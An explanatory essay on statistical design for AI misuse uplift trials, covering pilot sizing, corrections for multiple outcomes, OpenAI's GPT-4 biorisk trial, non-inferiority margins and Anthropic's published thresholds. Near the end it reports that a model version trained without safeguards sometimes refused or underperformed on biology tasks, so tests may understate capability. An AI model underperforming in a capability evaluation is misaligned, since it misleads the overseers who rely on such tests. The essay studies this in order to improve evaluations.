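Under the plan's formula, a trial with the observed base rate would need about 160 people per arm to detect an odds ratio of 2.9 with 90% power, and about 275 per arm to detect a risk ratio of 2.15. Hong and colleagues suggest that future researchers run larger pilots to estimate the base rate, or give participants more time.

There is no agreed size for a pilot (Teare, Dimairo and colleagues, 2014, *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*). The trial protocol *Health trainer-led motivational intervention plus usual care for people under community supervision* cites a recommendation of at least 120 people in total when the outcome is yes or no. For an eight-week laboratory study, a pilot of that size would be almost as large as the trial.

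A much smaller pilot of a single task might have been enough. If 15 novices had attempted molecular cloning with only the internet, about three would have succeeded at the rate later observed. Had the assumed rate of 58.5% been correct, the chance of three or fewer successes would have been about 0.3%. The pilot would have needed to give participants as much time as the trial did, but it would not have needed an AI arm or the other two tasks. It would not have given a precise base rate for all three tasks together, but it would have shown that 18.8% was much too high.

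Researchers can also recalculate the sample size for a range of base rates before they start. This takes very little work, but a survey cited by Tavernier and Giraudeau found that only 3% of 446 trial protocols allowed for such uncertainty. They also recommend planning for 90% power to leave a margin for error. Active Site did that, but the margin was too small for an error this large.

Researchers can also correct the sample size during the trial. In an internal pilot, they use data from the first part of the trial to re-estimate the base rate or a related quantity, then recruit more people if necessary. They can do this blinded, using only the success rate across both arms combined, as *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (2025) proposes for one type of medical trial. Blinding matters because adjusting the sample size to the estimated effect can bias the final test.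 FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline for drug trials, warns that this can more than double the risk of a false positive if the analysis ignores the adjustment.

Active Site could not have used this method without changing its schedule. It assigned all 153 people to their arms in one batch, and the primary outcome took most of the eight weeks to emerge, so enrolment had ended before the base rate was clear. According to the FDA draft, adaptive designs may not be worthwhile when enrolment is fast relative to the time the outcome takes to emerge.

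Running the trial in two waves of about 76 people would have let Active Site re-estimate the sample size after the first wave. The plan implied about 22 successes in that wave, but the observed rates imply only four or five. PANDA's *Sample Size Re-estimation (SSR)*, a guide from the University of Sheffield, advises making the first stage large enough for a precise estimate, but even a rough estimate would have revealed such a large gap. Active Site would then have needed money and laboratory space for perhaps 240 more people, or longer sessions, while newer AI models came out.

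The trial did give later researchers a measured base rate of 6.6%. Righetti, writing for METR, counts this among the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed so much about what novices could do. With that base rate, a repeat with the same number of people would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find.

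## The case for strict significance tests, and the dispute over correcting for many outcomes

In Active Site's trial, the AI arm had a higher success rate on four of the five laboratory tasks but a slightly lower one on the primary outcome. Hong and colleagues had registered the primary outcome before the trial began, so they could not choose which result to headline after seeing the data. Supporters of strict significance tests want researchers in every uplift study to name one outcome, one test and one significance level in advance, then report the result whatever it is.

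### Why the test should come before the data

Suppose the volunteers in the invented study had worked on five tasks instead of one, with unrelated results across tasks. If the chatbot were useless, a critic who tested each task at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of finding at least one significant effect to publicise. If the chatbot helped on every task and each test had 80% power, the developer would have a 67% chance of finding at least one non-significant result to publicise. A single test chosen in advance has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect.

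This protection matters most when the people running or reading a study care about the result. AI developers run many of the trials on their own models, and their critics often have firm views too. The two sides may never agree on how likely uplift was to begin with, or on how bad it would be to miss it, but they can still agree on a test before either knows which side the result will favour.

Uplift studies can give researchers many results to choose from. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Its grading scheme gives each chemical or biological plan about 29 separate scores. The study also measured uplift separately for writing a plan from scratch and for revising an existing one. Gupta and colleagues argue that even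 a controlled study is hard to interpret unless its threshold was set beforehand.

Drug regulators reached a similar view long ago. In a draft guideline quoted by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, the FDA accepts that new analyses of a failed trial can suggest hypotheses for later testing, but does not consider them definitive. Its reason is that people's wish for success can influence which analyses they choose.

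*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a single primary outcome, or a composite score whose weights the researchers justify and register in advance. It also sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel claims about AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In a two-sided test with 25 people per arm, the stricter level raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.79 to 1.03 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would take 107 people per arm instead of 63.

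### Three ways to correct for several tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. If the tests are independent and none of the effects is real, it is:

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

Here m is the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, the rate is 23% for five tests, 72% for 25 and 92% for 50. It is lower when the outcomes are related, because false alarms then tend to occur together. Most drug trials measure several outcomes, as FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) notes, so medical statisticians have developed many ways to control this rate.

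The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. With five tests and an alpha of 0.05, a result is significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.01. The probability of at least one false positive is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for each test, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however the outcomes are related. If the outcomes are closely related, the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

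Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer effects. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The threshold can rise because, once the analyst has rejected one null hypothesis, at most m − 1 true ones remain that could cause a false alarm.

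The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared effects that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, the third with 3α/m, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then declares an effect for that outcome and for every outcome with a smaller p-value. The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive correlation.

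The table applies all three to invented p-values from five tasks.

| Task | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, tasks A to D are all significant. Only A remains significant under Bonferroni. Holm stops at C, so A and B remain significant, and all four do under Benjamini–Hochberg.

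The right procedure depends on what people will do with the results. Zhang and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg when comparing the written responses of novices with and without AI across several sets of biology tasks. That suits a broad search for patterns, where a few false positives among many real effects do little harm. If a single significant result would delay a model's release, the family-wise error rate is more relevant.

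### OpenAI's trial of 50 experts and 50 students

OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 shows how much the correction for many outcomes can affect a study's conclusions. Each participant worked alone on five research tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and most finished in about three hours. In the AI arm, only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests.

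OpenAI measured five outcomes for every task: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken, and how difficult the participant found it. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company, wrote the grading rubrics. An expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 on the first three outcomes without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

On average, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, although OpenAI cautioned that these gains might partly reflect the length of answers written with a language model. Innovation scores were low in both arms. GPT-4 did not make people faster or significantly change how hard they found the tasks.

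OpenAI ran a separate one-sided t-test for every combination of measure, task and cohort, for a total of 50. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. A second set of tests, based on ranks instead of averages, gave the same result. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

According to a footnote, however, the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Walsh states more broadly that the results would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote supports this only for total accuracy.

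The footnote gives no p-value and doesn't specify which participants it covers, but it probably doesn't refer to the students alone. With 25 people per arm, the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if participants' average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, which is a very small spread on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant with a standard deviation as high as 1.85 points.

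### What the correction costs with 25 people per arm

The report does not give the number by which OpenAI divided alpha. It could have been 5 if OpenAI corrected for the tasks within each measure and cohort, 25 if it corrected for all the tests within one cohort, or 50 if it corrected for every test in the trial. The table shows the consequences for a one-sided test with 25 people per arm, using the normal approximation.

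| Number of tests in the correction | Significance level for each test | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Power to detect an effect of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 56% |
| 25 | 0.002 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 27% |

Going from one test to five raises the minimum detectable effect by 0.20 standard deviations, about as much as going from five to 50. To correct for 50 tests and still detect an effect of 0.70, OpenAI would have needed two and a half times as many participants, or about 63 per arm.

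The correction also changes who benefits from a long list of outcomes. In a drug trial, the company usually wants a significant result. *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics*, a 2010 textbook chapter, warns that uncorrected tests can lead to the approval of an ineffective treatment, so the correction restrains the company, which has the strongest motive to exaggerate. An AI developer, by contrast, usually prefers to find no uplift. Every outcome it adds makes a Bonferroni correction stricter, which makes that reassuring result more likely.

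Accuracy alone would have required ten tests, one for each task and cohort, with a minimum detectable effect of 0.97. If OpenAI divided the significance threshold by 50, including the other four measures raised the minimum detectable effect to 1.11. Nothing indicates that OpenAI chose its measures to raise it, and it volunteered the footnote. But a Bonferroni correction protects against biased choices in both directions only if the researchers fix the list of outcomes in advance.

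### Was there one obvious question?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. The correction guards against fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one happens to work. OpenAI's trial had an obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. One t-test on total accuracy answers it, and by OpenAI's own account that test is significant. Marcus called the error the opposite of p-hacking, because it hid an effect instead of inventing one, and thought it was probably inadvertent.

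The best reply is that the question looks more obvious once the results are in. Before the trial, a reasonable person might have chosen accuracy or completeness as the main measure. They could have compared experts, students or both, using either average scores or the number of people who reached a dangerous level. Those choices allow 12 different main tests. Marcus's own essay relies on more than one, since it also cites the number of experts with high scores. A reader who accepts whichever test turns out significant faces a false-positive rate above 5%, even though each test looks like the only one.

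This reply weakens OpenAI's analysis too. The report mentions no pre-registration, so nothing in it shows that OpenAI chose its 50 tests, or the number it divided by, before seeing the data. By the strict standard, the trial has no confirmatory result in either direction.

Marcus still has the stronger argument about which test fits the question. OpenAI reports accuracy first and states its headline conclusion in terms of it. Total accuracy is also more relevant than whether GPT-4 helped with one particular task, because a person planning an attack would need to get several stages right. OpenAI should have reported the total accuracy result and its p-value in the main text, as suggestive evidence of uplift. The result would still need replication, since significant estimates from small studies tend to be too high. Marcus wanted a follow-up with more experts and a single pre-registered test,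 which supporters of strict tests would also recommend.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend lenient corrections for misuse studies because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They want researchers to pre-register their studies and to report corrected and uncorrected p-values alongside effect sizes and confidence intervals. OpenAI itself said that standard significance tests are designed to limit false positives rather than false negatives. Publishing both p-values would have let readers see how much the conclusion depended on the correction, but researchers still have to choose beforehand which p-value should guide a decision.

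### Why five tasks out of five is weaker evidence than it looks

Marcus made a second statistical argument that doesn't require a t-test. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting tails every time, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Unlike coin flips, the five comparisons are correlated, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If random assignment put more of the skilled biologists in the AI arm by chance, that arm would tend to do better on *every* task, even if GPT-4 didn't help.

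The size of the error depends on how strongly a person's scores on different tasks are correlated. The table below gives the chance that the AI arm would have the higher average on all five tasks if AI access made no difference, assuming the gaps follow bell curves.

| Correlation between a person's scores on any two tasks | Chance that the AI arm leads on all five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 10 |
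| 0.5 | 1 in 6 |

The exact probability would differ for counts of high scorers, because small counts often tie. But a moderate correlation is enough to make an apparently significant result unremarkable.

One of the academics who read Marcus's draft made a similar point using both cohorts, noting that nine of ten comparisons went in the same direction. If the comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least nine going in the predicted direction would be 1.1%. The experts and students were different people, so the two cohorts are independent, but the five tasks within each cohort are related. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same cohort, the chance rises to 8.3%.

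Readers of Active Site's trial could make the same mistake on a larger scale by treating its steps as independent. Hong and colleagues divided four laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. If the steps were independent and each arm were equally likely to lead on any step, the AI arm would lead on at least 21 about once in 180,000 trials. But the steps within a task come in sequence, so a participant who never starts a task completes none of its steps, and an early lead for one arm can carry through the whole task. Hong and colleagues avoided this error by analysing the furthest step each participant reached, which gives one result per person for each task.

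A valid version of Marcus's argument would treat each person as a unit. An analyst could run a permutation test, shuffling the labels "AI" and "internet-only" among the experts thousands of times. Keeping each person's five scores together in every shuffle accounts for the correlation among them. The share of shuffles in which the AI arm leads on all five tasks estimates the chance Marcus was after.

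### Alternatives to correcting every test

The simplest alternative is to choose a single primary outcome. This needs no correction, so a study with 25 people per arm keeps its one-sided minimum detectable effect of 0.70. Researchers treat all other outcomes as secondary and use them as leads for later studies. But a poor choice of primary outcome can waste much of the trial, as Active Site found.

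A composite score reduces that risk by combining several outcomes into one. Averaging also removes some of the noise in individual tasks. With five equally variable tasks and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard deviation of a person's average is 66% of that for a single task. If AI access improves every task equally, the smallest gain that a test of the average can detect is about 0.47 single-task standard deviations, compared with 0.90 for five separate tests with a Bonferroni correction.

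But if AI access helps with just one task, averaging dilutes the effect. Suppose the gain is 0.90 standard deviations on that task and zero on the other four. The corrected test on that task has 80% power, while the test of the average has about 25%. This could matter for misuse, because an AI system might be most dangerous if it solved the one problem that usually stops people. A composite therefore works best when researchers expect AI access to help with all the tasks, or when they can justify giving the critical task more weight.

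With a hierarchy of tests, researchers rank their outcomes in advance. They test the first at the full 5% level and move to the next only if the first is significant. The family-wise error rate stays at 5% because a false positive can occur only if they reject the first true null hypothesis in the sequence, which has a 5% chance of happening. OpenAI could have put total accuracy first, then completeness, then the individual tasks. However, if the first result isn't significant, no later outcome can be declared significant, however small its p-value.

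Researchers use global tests to check whether AI access had any effect across the whole set of outcomes. The permutation test described above is one example, and a t-test on total accuracy serves much the same purpose when all the effects are in the same direction. A global test is good at detecting many small, consistent gains, but a significant result does not show which tasks the AI system helped with. Someone designing safeguards would need that detail, though a developer deciding whether to release a model may not.

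Active Site used a single primary outcome and did not correct its tests of four secondary outcomes, the success rates for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues explained that adjustment would be overly conservative because each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill. That is reasonable if each test answers its own question, such as whether AI helps people grow cells, but not if the tests support the broader claim that AI helps with at least one skill. For that claim, distinct skills make the problem worse, because unrelated tests are more likely than related ones to produce at least one false alarm. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a family-wise error rate of up to 19%.

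The choice affected how strong the cell-culture result looked. In the AI arm, 69% of participants succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% in the internet-only arm (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended regularly, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value of 0.0125 or less, so neither result would pass. A strict hierarchy of tests would have ruled out any confirmatory claim about cell culture once the primary outcome failed to reach significance.

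Hong and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". They cited the time and number of attempts people needed, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). But that was one of several exploratory comparisons of speed, also made without a correction. Their claim is stronger than the evidence supports, although the results point in a consistent direction and cell culture seems a sensible primary outcome for a future trial.

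## The case for equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Naming a test in advance stops researchers from picking a convenient result, but it doesn't settle how to treat an inconclusive trial. The usual null hypothesis is that the AI system provides no uplift, so a developer who recruits too few people to detect uplift keeps the presumption of safety. Supporters of equivalence and non-inferiority tests would instead start from the null hypothesis that dangerous uplift exists, which a developer would have to reject before claiming safety. A very small trial is unlikely to reject it, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people.

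Energy and aviation companies have long had to demonstrate that a system is safe before they deploy it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* recommends the same for the most capable AI models. The demonstration would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test needs a margin, the largest uplift that would still count as unimportant, which researchers have to set before the study. Suppose the margin in the invented study of 50 volunteers is 15 points. To show that the chatbot makes no important difference in either direction, the researchers test two null hypotheses, one that the true gap is −15 points or lower and one that it is +15 or higher. They run each test at the 5% level and declare equivalence only if they reject both. They don't need to correct for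 running two tests, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

Researchers can declare equivalence at the 5% level whenever the whole 90% confidence interval fits between the two margins. Rejecting the upper hypothesis requires the observed gap to be at least 1.68 standard errors (the one-sided threshold for 50 people) below +15, and rejecting the lower one requires it to be at least as far above −15. The 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it extends the same 1.68 standard errors on either side of the observed gap.

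In the invented study, the observed gap is 10 points, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 19.5. The interval extends past the 15-point margin, so the researchers can't declare equivalence. With a 20-point margin, they could have. They could also have reported a significant uplift in a one-sided test, because the interval excludes zero. The two findings don't conflict, since an effect can be real and still too small to be a concern.

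### The one-sided version for misuse

A misuse study can drop the lower test, because a chatbot that makes would-be attackers worse at their task is not a safety concern. The null hypothesis is then that uplift is at or above the margin. The researchers reject it, and declare uplift acceptably small, if the upper limit of the 90% interval lies below the margin.

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. They typically use it to show that a cheaper or gentler new drug is not worse than the standard one by more than a set amount. In a misuse study, the AI system corresponds to the new drug, the internet to the standard drug, and success at the task to the bad outcome.

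Drug safety offers an even closer parallel. In 2008, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not cause too many heart attacks and strokes. Before approval, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA published both margins and applied them to the upper limit rather than the point estimate.

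### How many people it takes to rule out an effect

The sample-size formula follows from the same steps as the minimum detectable effect, except that the distances run down from the margin instead of up from zero. The true uplift must lie 2.49 standard errors below the margin (1.645 for alpha plus 0.84 for power), which gives:

participants per arm = 2 × (z for alpha + z for power)² / (margin − true uplift)²

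Both the margin and the true uplift are in standard deviations of individual scores. The table uses a one-sided 5% level and 80% power.

| Margin | Per arm, if true uplift is zero | Per arm, if true uplift is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 198 |
| 0.2 | 310 | 1,237 |

If the true uplift is zero, ruling out an effect takes as many people as detecting an effect of that size in a one-sided test. With 25 people per arm, a trial can rule out an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, and with ten per arm, about 1.2. But current AI systems probably help people somewhat, so the last column is more realistic. If a model provides half the tolerable uplift, showing that its uplift is tolerable takes four times as many participants as it would if the model provided none.

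A full equivalence test needs more people than a non-inferiority test because it has to rule out differences larger than the margin in both directions. With no true difference and a margin of 0.5, it needs 69 people per arm instead of 50.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is:

participants per arm = (z for alpha + z for power)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (margin − true difference)²

At a base rate of 6.6%, a doubling would add 6.6 percentage points. If the AI system makes no difference, a trial needs about 175 people per arm to rule out an increase of that fixed size. Showing that the risk ratio is below 2, whatever the base rate turns out to be, takes more people because the trial must also estimate the base rate. The usual calculation, on the logarithm of the risk ratio, gives about 365 per arm. That is nearly five times as many people as in Active Site's trial, whose 95% interval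 for the risk ratio reached 2.62.

### Where a margin could come from

The formulas say nothing about how large a margin should be. In principle, it could come from a model of the risk. If AI access changes only the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, then:

largest tolerable risk ratio = 1 + (tolerated extra attacks per year) / (attempts per year × chance of success without AI)

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI, and a government will tolerate one extra successful attack every 200 years. The margin is then a risk ratio of 1.5. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without AI, the margin is 6. Nobody knows real success rates to within a factor of ten, so the margin is very uncertain. If the AI system doubled the number of attempts, the extra successful attacks would exceed the government's limit in the first case even with no uplift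 per attempt.

The next step is to translate a real-world risk ratio into a score on a trial. A trial of written plans covers only part of an attack. If an attack has three stages and AI access multiplies the chance of passing each one by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of passing all three by 2.7. The margin for a trial of one stage would therefore have to be much tighter than the margin for the whole attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 states that the company is unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model, which the card doesn't publish.

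Developers have several reasons not to publish their margins. Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, though it shares the complete assessment with outside testing partners. Developers also lack information that governments hold. Anthropic cited its limited understanding of the relevant actors, due partly to restrictions on access to information, as a reason it could not rule out state-level risks more firmly. Governments know more about attackers, but publishing a margin could reveal what they know. They would also be disclosing how much extra risk of mass death they are prepared to accept, which politicians are unlikely to do voluntarily.

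Most developers have no recent trial to apply a margin to. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it compared. Those six included OpenAI, whose published trial tested GPT-4.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has published more numerical limits than most AI developers. It calls many of its tests "rule-out" evaluations, which the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines as tests designed to establish that a model falls below a capability threshold. Non-inferiority tests have the same aim. The table lists the limits for Anthropic's recent trials with people. In the table, a critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin a protocol by itself.

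| Model and trial | Published | Participants | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, acquisition plan | May 2025 | 8–10 per group | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology protocol | November 2025 | 10 AI, 11 internet-only | Over 2×, or under 4.5 critical failures out of 18, an important signal | 1.97×; 5.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, virology protocol | February 2026 | 10 AI | Under 1.8 critical failures | 6.6 failures |
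| Claude Opus 4.6, creative biology | February 2026 | 20 in total | A significant difference, with some full successes | About 2×; no plan judged likely to succeed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol | April 2026 | 12 AI, 6 internet-only | Under 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 failures |

The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans in the acquisition trial. Average scores were 25% for the internet-only group, 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic says the limits of 2.8× and 5× came from its threat analysis. But if 100% is the maximum score, no result could have reached the 5× limit, because perfect plans would have scored four times the internet-only average.

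Anthropic compared the point estimates with the limits and gave no intervals for the ratios. It reported margins of ±13 percentage points for the internet-only and Claude Opus 4 averages and ±11 for the Claude Sonnet 4 average, but did not say what they represent. The table gives approximate 90% intervals for uplift under three possible meanings of these margins, assuming nine people per group.

| Meaning of ± | Claude Opus 4 (2.53×) | Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
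|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.9 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.0 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| Standard error | 1.0 to 6.3 | 0.7 to 4.4 |

For Claude Opus 4, the upper limit exceeds 2.8 on every reading of the ±, so the trial fails a non-inferiority test. Anthropic reached the same conclusion by judgment. Although the estimate was below 2.8, the company considered it too close to rule out dangerous help to people with basic technical training, and added stricter safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of this step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic did not add those safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a decision the interval supports if the ± is a standard deviation but not if it is a standard error.

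The Claude Opus 4.5 result was even closer to its limit, with an estimated uplift of 1.97× against a limit of 2×. If one of the ten AI users had scored about ten percentage points higher, the estimate would have reached 2×. Anthropic's later card gives the AI users' average in that trial as 61%, compared with the 66.8% first reported, a change nearly six times as large as the rise in the average that would have brought the estimate to 2×. With so few people, the estimate can't show that uplift is below the limit. Anthropic did describe the limit as highly conservative, because one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable and the average AI user made almost six.

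Such counts of failures describe only the AI arm, so they don't measure uplift, but they can still be better evidence than the ratios. According to Anthropic, the best protocol written with Claude Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and 10 of the 12 people had at least four. Regardless of how the remaining scores were spread, a 90% interval around the average of 4.3 could hardly extend below three, so the trial shows that the average was above 1.8.

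But the 1.8 limit was new. The average of 4.3 would have been an "important signal" under the 4.5 limit that Anthropic registered for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced that limit in February 2026, after consulting experts, because it judged that 1.8 better represents the obstacles people meet when carrying out a protocol. The latest result at the time was 6.6, which would not have met either limit, so Anthropic wasn't excusing a bad result. Still, a developer can reassure itself more easily if it can change the margin between models.

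The creative biology trial worked like an ordinary significance test, where the default is no uplift until the data show otherwise. Anthropic registered that it would need to see a significant difference between the groups and some full successes. With ten people per arm, a two-sided test has at least 80% power only for effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Anthropic also counted the lack of a significant difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as part of its evidence of limited capability, though a comparison that small could easily miss a real improvement.

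### Claude Mythos 5.1 and its outside review

By late 2026, the main question for Anthropic was whether a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a *novel* weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion in September, based mainly on experts' ratings of how much the model helped them.

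It also describes a defensive planning exercise with five teams, two with specialists in the relevant field and three with general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic accepted the organizers' interpretation that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is an alarming equivalence claim, but the exercise was far too small to support it. With two teams against three, the 90% interval for the difference would extend about 2.1 standard deviations on either side of zero even if the two groups' averages were identical.

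Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold for novel weapons. But they criticized the decision for relying on subjective judgments from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also wanted independent assessors to check Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

The number of experts matters because of a benchmark Anthropic had set in April for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic would take the risk of novel weapons seriously if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top rating for uplift. If none of 12 biologists gives that rating, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of similar experts who would do so is 22%, which rules out a third. If none of three chemists does, the upper limit is 63%, so a third remains possible.

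### Why a careless trial looks safe

A non-inferiority test keeps a small sample from being mistaken for evidence of safety, but it doesn't protect against bad execution. The two arms' scores become more alike if participants barely use the chatbot or don't know how to prompt it, if people in the internet-only arm secretly use one, or if graders can't tell a good plan from a bad one. In an ordinary significance test, these faults reduce power but don't create false alarms. In a non-inferiority test, they make it easier to declare the model safe.

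The effect can be large. Suppose the margin and the true uplift are both 0.5 standard deviations. A well-run trial would then wrongly declare safety 5% of the time. If 90% of the AI arm and 20% of the internet-only arm use a chatbot, as in the earlier example, the expected gap falls to 0.35 standard deviations.

| Participants per arm | Wrongly declared safe, well-run trial | Wrongly declared safe, careless trial |
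|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 19% |
| 200 | 5% | 44% |
| 400 | 5% | 68% |

More participants make the problem worse, because the trial measures the wrong quantity more precisely. A developer who has to pass this test therefore has reason to run a large trial but not a careful one. This seems to be the approach's most serious weakness. It doesn't justify going back to ordinary significance tests, though, because people who read a non-significant result as evidence of safety make the same mistake with less data.

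Some of Anthropic's own tests may have understated what its models can do. Participants in the Claude Sonnet 4 trial used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic acknowledged was probably less capable than the final one. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, even a version trained without safeguards sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks, although Anthropic did not think this changed the conclusions. Outside reviewers suspected a similar fault in an automated test that compared the model with human experts, because they estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources.

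If a fifth of the participants in each arm drop out and are counted as failures, both success rates fall by a fifth. The gap in percentage points also shrinks by a fifth, but the risk ratio stays the same. A margin stated as a risk ratio is therefore less vulnerable to equal dropout, as long as enough successes remain to estimate the ratio.

### What drug trials do about it

Medical researchers have the same problem, because any two drugs will look alike in a trial where most patients skip their pills. Their main safeguard is evidence of assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect a difference if there is one. The most direct way to get this evidence is to add a third arm with a known result. For example, a trial comparing a new painkiller with a standard one might also include a placebo. If the standard painkiller doesn't beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected an inferior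 new drug either, so finding no difference between the two painkillers is not evidence that they work equally well.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot that would have failed such a check. In 2024, eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot produced no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence for or against uplift.

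An uplift study could add a group that receives help known to work, such as an experienced coach for a harmless practice task. If the coached group does no better than the internet-only arm, the researchers can't claim that the AI system is safe. The added group can be small if the coach's effect is large. With 50 people in the internet-only arm, about eight coached participants are enough to detect a gain of one standard deviation. But a trial that detects an effect that large might still miss one close to the margin. Weaker help, worth about half a standard deviation, would make a more convincing check but would require about 50 people in the added group. Neither check would reveal whether participants had used the AI system badly. Training them beforehand and logging their use would help with that.

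Regulators also ask for two analyses, one that counts everyone in the arm to which they were assigned and one that counts only those who followed the instructions. A claim of non-inferiority is more credible if both support it. The second analysis has its own bias, because people who follow instructions may be more able or more motivated than the rest, and this difference may not be the same in each arm. Active Site's two analyses agreed, which is mildly reassuring about dropout but doesn't show how well people used the models.

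In drug trials, small losses can also add up to a useless drug if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one. Similarly, if each new AI model could add up to 0.3 standard deviations of uplift over the previous one and still pass, five generations could add 1.5. Comparing every model with the same baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, which is a fixed baseline as long as the internet-only arm really is limited to those tools.

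## The case for Bayesian estimates with credible bounds

A non-inferiority test still gives a yes-or-no answer, which depends on a margin that few developers have published. Supporters of Bayesian estimates would instead give decision-makers a probability distribution over uplift, which shows how likely each possible effect size is. Governments worried about different effects, such as a doubling of the success rate or a 20% rise, could each find the probability they need from the same analysis.

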